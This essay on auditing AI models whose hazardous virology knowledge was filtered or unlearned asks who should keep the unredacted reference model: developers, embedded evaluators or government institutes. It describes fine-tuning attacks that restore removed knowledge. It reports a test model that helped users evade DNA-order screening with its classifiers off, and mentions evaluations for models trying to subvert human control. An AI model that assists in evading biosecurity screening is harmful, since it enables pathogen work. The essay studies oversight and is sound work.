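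A model that can predict text also can't necessarily answer questions. Rathi and Radford tried medical exams on their smaller models and found that even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect. They could use the exams only at 1.8 billion weights, and only after choosing training data rich in educational text. Small models are even less likely to reveal anything about designing a pathogen. They are safe to keep because they lack that ability, but for the same reason, testing them shows little about a model that has it.

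### A public stand-in

Auditors can learn about a redaction method from models that anyone may download. The fullest set comes from the data-filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues. Each of their main models was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion contained more instructions and specialised material. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

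Their proxy questions came from a public collection in which always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent right. They therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 for the multiple-choice test. For a harder test with 1,076 questions, they had the model rate each possible answer without seeing the others.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
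|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25 percent on either biology test. The filter therefore removed all of the model's advantage over guessing on the harder test, but only about 42 percent of it on the multiple-choice test. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at eliminating wrong options. The filter barely changed the model's general ability.

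For the 10,000-step attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the documents that supplied the filter's telltale terms, in two passes totaling about 305 million tokens. They ran the same attack on an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, one of the unlearning methods that scramble a model's internal signals. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing safeguards of that kind. Circuit breaking soon failed even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text, but that fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

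This contrast helps an auditor who has no reference model. When an attack fails on a redacted model, the knowledge may be missing or the attack may be poor. If the same attack recovers the knowledge from a public model that certainly contains it, the auditor can rule out a poor attack, at least for models of that kind.

No defence in the study, including filtering, withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer. The researchers also trained filtered models on false biology, hoping to make the ignorance more durable, but this often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues, who treat it as enough to restore the lost performance, estimate that one such run costs about 50 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be a bigger obstacle, since the fine-tuning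 documents and the question set cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. Their attacks establish only a minimum for what a determined attacker could recover.

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models but withheld the documents their filter had removed. Four of the models were trained on unfiltered data: the finished baseline, a version saved before the last 50 billion tokens of training, and two versions of the baseline with circuit breaking added. Publishing these four was reasonable because they are weak. The team trained the baseline only until it passed 50 percent on the original question set, and better models of the same size were already public.

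These models show that a careful filter can work, but not that Heron's developer ran one carefully or that its unlearning succeeded. An auditor also cannot simply substitute the public baseline's score for the original Heron's in the recovery formula, because a reference model that knows more or less than the original distorts the result in the ways already described. A public model that knew as much as Heron would be a closer substitute, but it would also give a thief less reason to steal Heron.

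### Experts, graders and hashed answers

Virologists who already have the knowledge can do part of the reference model's work. They can write questions, confirm that the questions have answers, and judge whether a reply would help someone in a laboratory. Employing them creates no new knowledge, and nobody can copy a person's memory onto a drive. But an expert can reveal what they know, give in to pressure or leave for another employer, so the auditor has to rely on background checks and security clearances. The questions, model answers and transcripts need guarding too. A panel reading long answers also could not keep up with an auditor who tests a model every few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

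An auditor without an unredacted model could use another model to grade the answers. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, grade answers to health questions for relevance, coherence and correctness. It could judge correctness because it has medical knowledge. By the same reasoning, a model that can reliably distinguish good advice about enhancing a virus from bad advice must have considerable knowledge of virology. An auditor who had deleted the unredacted model would therefore still depend on a dangerous one. A less knowledgeable grader could use an answer key, but someone would have to keep the key secure.

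*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes an answer key that nobody can read. Each expert writes questions with short answers and puts every answer through a hash function, the same kind of one-way calculation used to fingerprint a model's weights. The calculation includes the question, so an attacker can't prepare one table of hashes for the whole test. The experts then answer one another's questions and hash those answers as well. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered or whose hashed answers disagree, and publishes the rest with their hashed answers. A developer can then hash a model's answer and check whether it matches. Neither the auditor nor the developer needs to see the correct answer in advance.

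Anyone can guess the answers, and a slow hash function makes guessing take more computing time but does not prevent it. The function Bricman suggests, at one possible setting, takes one core of an ordinary processor about a minute per guess. Trying all four options of a multiple-choice question would take four minutes, so most of the tests described so far would be unsuitable. Trying a list of 10,000 possible chemicals would take a week on one core but less than two hours on 100. A language model could shorten the search by putting the most likely candidates first, even if its own first answer was usually wrong.

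The format has other limits. Answers must match character for character, so the test cannot cover the explanations and laboratory plans that would worry an official most. A developer running the test privately can lie about the score. The questions are public, and Bricman warns that they may draw attention to dangerous subjects. Adding less sensitive questions as decoys would help to hide the important ones, but if only a tenth of the questions were sensitive, a model could score 90 percent without answering any of those. Hashing makes the answer key much safer to publish, but the experts still know the answers, and a hashed key cannot show how well the deleted model would have done.

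### When a better attack appears

Suppose the company tests the original Heron, records its score of 71, and deletes the model. A year later, someone publishes a better attack. The auditor can still try it on the redacted model and the never-exposed control. In the earlier example, the attack raised the redacted model's score to 60, the control's to 50, and the original's to 75, which gave a surviving share of 40 percent. Without the original, the auditor has to use the recorded 71 in place of 75, which gives (60 − 50) / (71 − 50), or 48 percent, and that is close enough for many decisions.

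The error will not always be so small, and nobody can measure it without the original model. In the protein study, relying on the reference model's old score made one recovery look about three times its actual size.

The saved scores also cover only the questions and formats chosen before the deletion. If the developers of the models Shone and Dunlap tested had deleted the originals and kept only their scores for picking the letter of the right answer, nobody could have measured how much the originals knew when judged by full answers. Nor could anyone have compared the two models on new questions or compared their internal signals. A developer could save far more of the original's answers before deleting it, but a large enough collection of correct answers is itself hazardous.

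If the company deleted the original model, nobody could check the old scores either. Xue and colleagues point out that a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another, and that a provider may report only the favourable results. An outside auditor can repeat the tests and add others while the original exists, but can only examine the records after it is deleted. An independent auditor would therefore need to do the testing before the company deletes anything.

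A thorough audit may also recreate what the company deleted. If the new attack makes the redacted Heron as capable as the original, the auditor has a dangerous model and must secure it until it is erased. The company could also deliberately make a new reference model by fine-tuning the redacted model on the missing documents. But that would be a poor standard for judging a fine-tuning attack, because the auditor would be comparing one fine-tuned copy with another. Retraining the original from the beginning would avoid this problem but require another full training run.

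Either way, the company would have to keep the hazardous documents. It would have deleted the dangerous model but would still be storing a sorted collection of the material that O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker to find hardest to obtain.

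## The case for leaving the copy with the developer

The developer already has the unredacted model's weights, because it trained the model, and may have commercial reasons to keep them. The company behind Heron could sell the redacted version to the public and the original to approved biologists, much as Anthropic offers Fable to anyone and Mythos to organisations that apply. It would then have a reference model on its servers whether or not anybody audited the redaction. Sending the weights to an institute or an escrow company would add a second place they could be stolen from without removing the first.

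The developer can keep custody of the copy and give auditors access to it there. This suits the work, because auditing a redaction requires repeatedly fine-tuning two large models under the same attack and scoring them along the way. The developer has the chips, the training code and engineers who know how to use both. It also has the saved versions and training logs that connect the redacted Heron to the original. Another custodian would have to acquire all of that, probably by hiring the same engineers.

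Developers also have a selfish reason to guard the file. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so their owners badly want to prevent leaks. Outside evaluators are much smaller, and some have had security incidents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had two in 2026. In March attackers stole a key for using public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. Size helps developers protect the file but does not guarantee its security, since large developers have security failures too, including OpenAI's in July 2026.

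The argument is much weaker if the developer has no other use for the complete model. If the developer would otherwise have deleted the original Heron, keeping it for auditors adds years of risk. The audit can also create a second dangerous file if it involves fine-tuning away the original's refusals.

### Testing a model with its safeguards off

OpenAI already lets outsiders question a model it would never release. On 26 October 2026 it gave access to GPT-6.2 Astra to SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) followed on 2 December.

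The versions shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. Some had all the safeguards that customers would get. One had its biological classifiers turned off but kept whatever refusals OpenAI had trained into the model. An unreleased "railfree" version had neither the classifiers nor the trained refusals for biology.

The main finding came from a benchmark on evading the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of the requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Sometimes it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one but still helped with the evasion, and a user could have applied that help to the dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers off. The versions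 with full safeguards refused every request throughout. The trained refusals still matter, because an attacker may get around the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

SecureBio was testing safeguards, not knowledge removal, and the versions it tested still had the knowledge. On a test of practical virology, they got about 59 to 62 percent right of the questions they answered, while human experts got 21.6 percent. Still, this is the closest existing practice to the audit a redaction needs. If OpenAI unlearned virology from such a model, the railfree version could serve as the reference model, and SecureBio could ask both models the same questions.

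The test also shows how well the arrangement can work. OpenAI advised on how to get the best performance from the model, SecureBio kept control of its methods, and the company fixed a serious fault before release. SecureBio describes access to the model, with no transfer of weights. Its tests were knowledge questions, tasks for AI agents, a refusal benchmark and questioning by virologists. A redaction audit would also have to include fine-tuning attacks, which require much more access than SecureBio needed.

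### Outsiders in the building

Evaluators have been asking for more access for reasons unrelated to redaction. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is still training the model or using it internally. Auditors can also arrive too late to check a redaction. At the end, they see a redacted Heron and another model labeled "original". They could check that label if they had been present during training and had registered the original's fingerprint before anyone removed anything.

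In September 2026 several heads of AI companies endorsed having evaluators work inside the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on 15 October, under which a team from METR would get "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and desks. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), they can use internal tools and systems to roughly the same extent as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with that team. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work.

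OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a study of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior. Goodfire will study the models' internal signals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

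The contracts differ most in what the evaluators may see and publish.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's risk team can use | Anthropic has no veto but can require cuts |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, saved training versions, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for cuts to confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
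| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for cuts to non-public information; no results at all on internal-only models |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce may request more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what OpenAI refuses and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings.

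Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of that promise. Transluce agrees on the facts and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

An alignment study could still be done under these terms, but some of them would ruin a redaction audit, because the reference model is one the developer has decided not to release. Suppose an auditor worked on the original Heron under Transluce's terms, and the company had released only the redacted version. The auditor could publish the redacted model's scores before and after an attack, 34 and 60, but not the original's 71, so readers could not calculate what share of the lost score the attack recovered.

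Publishing only the share of the lost score that was recovered wouldn't get around the ban, because a reader who knows that the score rose by 26 points, and that this was 70 percent of the loss, can work out that the original model scored about 71. The developer has to either let the auditor publish the reference score or accept a report that gives a verdict without the evidence for it.

### A verdict without the evidence

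METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of that second kind of report. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to keep confidential details from other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted material.

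The assessment also shows that employee-like access may not include hands-on testing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models. That was reasonable for a question about the pace of research, but nobody can measure how much effort it takes to recover removed knowledge by interviewing engineers.

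On 27 November the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If Anthropic will not show charts about its research speed to a committee whose members are not competitors, a developer seems unlikely to show such a committee how much knowledge of pathogens its unredacted model contains.

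A report can be published without heavy cuts. Earlier in the year METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may lie in the subject, since a chart of research speed is more useful to a rival than a description of safety procedures. An old reference model's score on a virology test would probably be of little use to a rival, so a developer would have a weaker commercial excuse for hiding it. The developer might still have a security reason, because thieves who saw a high score would know that the file was worth stealing.

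In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on any evaluator's private judgment and argues that safety standards can't develop unless the evidence is public. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. A redaction audit is easier to standardise. It produces a few scores, and a developer could agree in advance to publish them whether or not they are favourable.

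### What the law requires

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code.

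A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Bucknall and colleagues pointed out that the draft code already included external evaluation. In the final code, published in July 2025, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and find none. Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safety mitigations.

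An auditor could argue that this last promise covers the original Heron. Under the code, filtering the training data is a safety mitigation, and unlearning seems to be one too, so the version before unlearning has fewer mitigations than the version on sale. But the code's example is a model without refusals, qualified by "if it exists", and a company can't give access to a model it has deleted.

Neither the Act nor the code requires a developer to keep a reference model. The code requires signatories to keep documentation about their models for years, but this requirement doesn't cover the weights.

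A law signed in July 2026 will make Illinois the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A duty to undergo an audit does not by itself oblige a company to preserve an unredacted model for the auditor. The company could delete the original Heron a week before the auditors arrived and still undergo the audit.

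### The company under audit makes the choices

A developer that holds the reference model has reasons to want it gone, or at least out of an auditor's reach. If someone finds an easy way to restore the redacted Heron's knowledge, an auditor could use the reference model to show how badly the redaction failed, which would embarrass the developer.

A developer that holds the copy decides which model the auditor sees. Bucknall and colleagues note that the version that sells best may not do best in an audit, so a developer has an incentive to swap one for the other. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about its contents. The fingerprints described earlier would serve as that identifier for a reference model.

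OpenAI also reviews and approves the individual Transluce staff who do the testing, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any custodian of a dangerous model would be reckless not to screen visitors. But a company could use the same power to keep out a critic, and an outsider would have trouble telling the difference.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

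Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges finds the comparison outrageous, because a bank examiner works for the government and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. Gyges is right on this point, but the charge that METR is too friendly to be critical is weaker. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. In November, METR disagreed with the company again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judging it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An auditor captured by the company would not have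 published either review. To its credit, Anthropic invited METR in after the first review, but nothing obliges it to do so again.

The third choice concerns the conditions of the test, which the developer can use to its advantage without breaking any rule. When an auditor runs questions on the company's machines, the company can record them. Bucknall and colleagues worry that recorded questions will end up in training data, making a high score meaningless as evidence of ability. When the test is meant to confirm a redaction, the danger is that the model scores low without having lost the dangerous knowledge, because a company that knows the 100 questions about virus transmission can make the model unlearn only those answers and leave the rest of the subject intact.

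The auditor can't simply forbid recording, because the company is lending out the most dangerous model it owns and has strong reason to watch what visitors ask it. Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of deadlock a mutual privacy problem, in which a model's owner and its evaluator each need something the other wants to keep private. In a redaction audit, the auditor needs access to the company's reference model, and the company needs to see the auditor's questions. An auditor can reduce the problem by saving some questions for a later round, but each question stays secret only until it is first used.

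Developers reply that if they could not redact material and set conditions, outsiders would get less access. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors if it were public, so outsiders should see it privately and publish reasoned conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. The case for secrecy is fair, and it is strong for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but it does not justify letting the audited company decide alone what stays secret.

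### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor inside a company also depends on its employees to mention, for example, that the archive holds a second saved version of Heron or that a colleague once restored the missing knowledge over a weekend. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports a case that may make employees more careful about sharing such information.

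On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details but said its work requires a high degree of trust.

The three researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate its July incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for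 putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They fear that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company that holds dangerous models needs rules about what its staff may pass on, and must be able to dismiss people who break them. But if employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, many will say as little as possible, which would damage an audit even if all three dismissals were justified.

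OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research covers conversations with staff, though mainly from the company's side. Under the rule Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer tells an auditor that the "original" Heron on the test machine is the wrong file. A registered fingerprint would let the auditor confirm that without the company's help. If the engineer instead says that the safety team found a cheaper attack and never wrote it down, the auditor would have to rediscover the attack before publishing it, or ask the company to confirm it.

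## The case for a government testing institute

If a government institute held the reference model, no company could dismiss the officials responsible for it, whereas Anthropic can end METR's arrangement at any time. The institute would have no product to launch, and its officials would answer to a legislature. When a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's missing evidence, the company declined. The committee would have more leverage over a public body, because Parliament approves such a body's budget and the committee could question its director in private.

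Governments also have long experience guarding secrets. They vet people before giving them access to classified material, and can prosecute anyone who leaks it. They already run buildings and networks meant to keep out foreign intelligence services, the most capable thieves a custodian is likely to face.

The best argument for a government institute is that it can use secret intelligence in its test questions. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute argued that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security information into their tests. Suppose an intelligence agency has learned that a terrorist group tried to grow a certain bacterium and gave up at a certain step. The most valuable test of the redacted Heron is whether it could get the group past that step. The agency could not let that question appear in a company's logs, because it reveals what the agency knows and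 may hint at who told it. An outside evaluator without the intelligence could not write the question. A government institute could, and would want to run the redacted and unredacted models on machines that the company can't monitor.

### What governments have today

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests,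 and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

Like the railfree model that SecureBio tested, such a version could serve as the reference model in a redaction audit.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It adds a separate channel through which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply to this access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are covered. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize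 mandatory licensing.

The order is poorly suited to a redaction audit. Heron's developer never intends to release the original Heron, so there is no release date to count back 30 days from. The NSA would judge the model on its hacking skill, and a model with deep knowledge of biological viruses might fall below the threshold. The review also covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, according to an Axios report cited in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). That leaves out the developers who cite data filtering as a reason to publish their weights, although their claims most need checking.

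CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is a better fit. Its mandate, on NIST's page of the same name, covers biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as hacking, but gives it the lead only in unclassified evaluations. To use an intelligence agency's secret questions, it would have to work with other parts of the government.

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, also depends on voluntary agreements. In 2025 it reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it in-depth access to their models, including tools and details of safeguards that were not public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and with attracting leading engineers despite paying less than the private sector, but point out that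 it has no legal power to make a company share anything.

None of these documents mentions a government body holding the weights of a developer's unreleased model. The executive order provides only for "access". NIST's announcement that developers "provide" models to CAISI could refer to a copy of the weights or to a login. Classified testing doesn't show that the government holds the weights either, because a developer could run the model for the government on its own machines if those machines were cleared for classified information. Some weights may have been transferred without any public record, but the available evidence supports only government access to the models, not custody of them.

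Government testers can hold model weights that are already public. CAISI, for example, has evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The closest known case of a government body keeping a reference model is the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, which included staff of the UK institute. But the team trained those small models itself, so the study is not a precedent for a company handing over its most dangerous model.

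### Test results that stay secret

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, the instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and sharing its findings with other agencies.

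In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House's science director to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). His reasons were largely about competition with China. He wrote that public findings help American researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also reads the executive order as letting the director of the NSA decide when to share test results with developers and researchers. The order's wording is ambiguous, and may let the director decide only which models count.

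NIST lists CAISI assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models released after the reported pause began, but none of an American model since June. This may have an innocent explanation, since CAISI can test a downloadable Chinese model without promising its developer confidentiality. But the people who most need a redaction audit's results would also include users of American models and other people those models could affect, and CAISI had never published much about American models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

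The rules for the new reviews are secret as well. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its testing framework and would show it only to selected companies. The administration finalized the framework that month and still hadn't released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So even if someone leaked that a model had passed, an outsider could not tell what it had to do to pass.

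If a government agency tests a model and publishes nothing, the public may not know that a test took place. In one respect, this is worse than the heavy cuts Anthropic made to METR's report, because METR could at least disclose that the cuts had been made.

Defenders of government custody can reply that secrecy is a policy that a legislature can change. A law could require the institute to publish the few scores a redaction audit produces while keeping the questions classified. Such a law would be an improvement on a contract with a developer, but it would also have to bind the executive, because in the American case the reported order to stop publishing came from the White House, not the companies.

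### Permission from Washington

The UK institute relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests, but in September 2026 that goodwill was not enough to guarantee access to new models. Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that Washington took this position "because they're American companies".

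Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The company announced that only certain American organizations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others, including foreign partners. On 22 September, two days before the Politico story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

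On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed sharing with foreign governments among the matters the unpublished framework left unclear.

An interruption of a few weeks would do little harm to a redaction audit. The larger difficulty is getting the weights. Washington hesitated even over access, which it could have cut off again at any time, and it would presumably be much more reluctant to let the weights of an unredacted American model leave the country for good. To hold any American developer's unredacted model, a British institute would need the consent of both the company and the US government.

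If the institute had held a copy of the original Heron since the day the company registered it, nobody in Washington could stop an audit five years later by telling the company to close an account. But because Washington couldn't withdraw access later, it has a reason to refuse custody at the start. Some proposals try to make refusal less likely by dividing custody among several states.

An American institute would not need foreign permission, but it would be exposed to changes in its own government. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. In the spring of 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out as its director after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Some officials complained to the Journal that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI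 was already doing. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) makes the broader criticism that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

A reference model may have to stay secure through several elections. An institute could be competent when it receives the model but lose half its engineers by the time someone publishes a better attack. Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves the resources for technical work unclear. Doubts about capacity also led the Federation of American Scientists to propose a new federally funded research center in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

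These are arguments for a permanent institution with its own statute and budget. They are objections to CAISI in its current form more than to government custody in general.

### A state that wants the capability

A government doesn't sell chatbots, but it may still have an interest in how the industry does. CAISI's mandate includes ensuring American dominance of international standards and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An institute with that mandate might hesitate to announce that an American company's redaction had failed.

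A more serious conflict arises when a state wants to use the capability it is supposed to check for. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* reported in May 2026 that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos while the company was withholding the model from the public because of its skill at hacking. A month later, the executive order put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models were capable enough for review. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump also signed a memorandum on 5 June directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

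The administration has put pressure on developers over such uses. According to Gizmodo, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to decide which organizations could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary. But The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the administration had blocked Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the month before, and restored access only after weeks of negotiation.

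The clearest recent example comes from cryptography. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced no pause. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

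The NSA had a good public reason to make such a request, because criminals could use a weakness in widely used encryption before anyone repaired it. But the NSA also breaks other countries' codes, and an unpublished weakness helps it do that. Outsiders cannot know how much each motive counted, and the agency's own staff might disagree about it.

This conflict probably wouldn't lead a government to approve a bad redaction deliberately, because a state that wanted a powerful hacking model for itself would still want the hacking knowledge removed from everyone else's copy. But an agency that found an easy way to restore the knowledge in a redacted model might keep the method secret if foreign targets used that model.

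The greater danger is that the government could misuse the copy of the original Heron that the company hands over for testing. An agency could later decide to run it for espionage, or refuse to delete it after the audits. The company would find it hard to object, or even to find out.

Government custody is easier to defend for a model with hazardous knowledge of biology than for one with hazardous cyber skills. Armed forces and intelligence services openly practise hacking, so they have a standing use for a model that is good at it. States that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention have renounced biological weapons, although the treaty allows defensive research, and defenders may want to know much of what an attacker would. The American executive order nevertheless gives an intelligence agency the central role and uses cyber capabilities as the test.

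A government could reduce the conflict by giving the reference model to a civilian body and making it illegal to use the model for anything except audits. An outside inspector could check a log of every run. NIST, which houses CAISI, is a civilian agency, but its separation from defense and intelligence work is currently weak. Staff from across the government can join CAISI's evaluations, and CAISI's mandate calls for it to coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

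Keeping the reference model from a government institute would not keep the capability from the state. The NSA used Mythos even though nobody had deposited the weights with a testing institute. If a developer already supplies its unredacted model to intelligence agencies, giving a civilian institute a copy adds some risk of misuse, but much less than if the state had no other source.

### The UK institute's incident in July 2026

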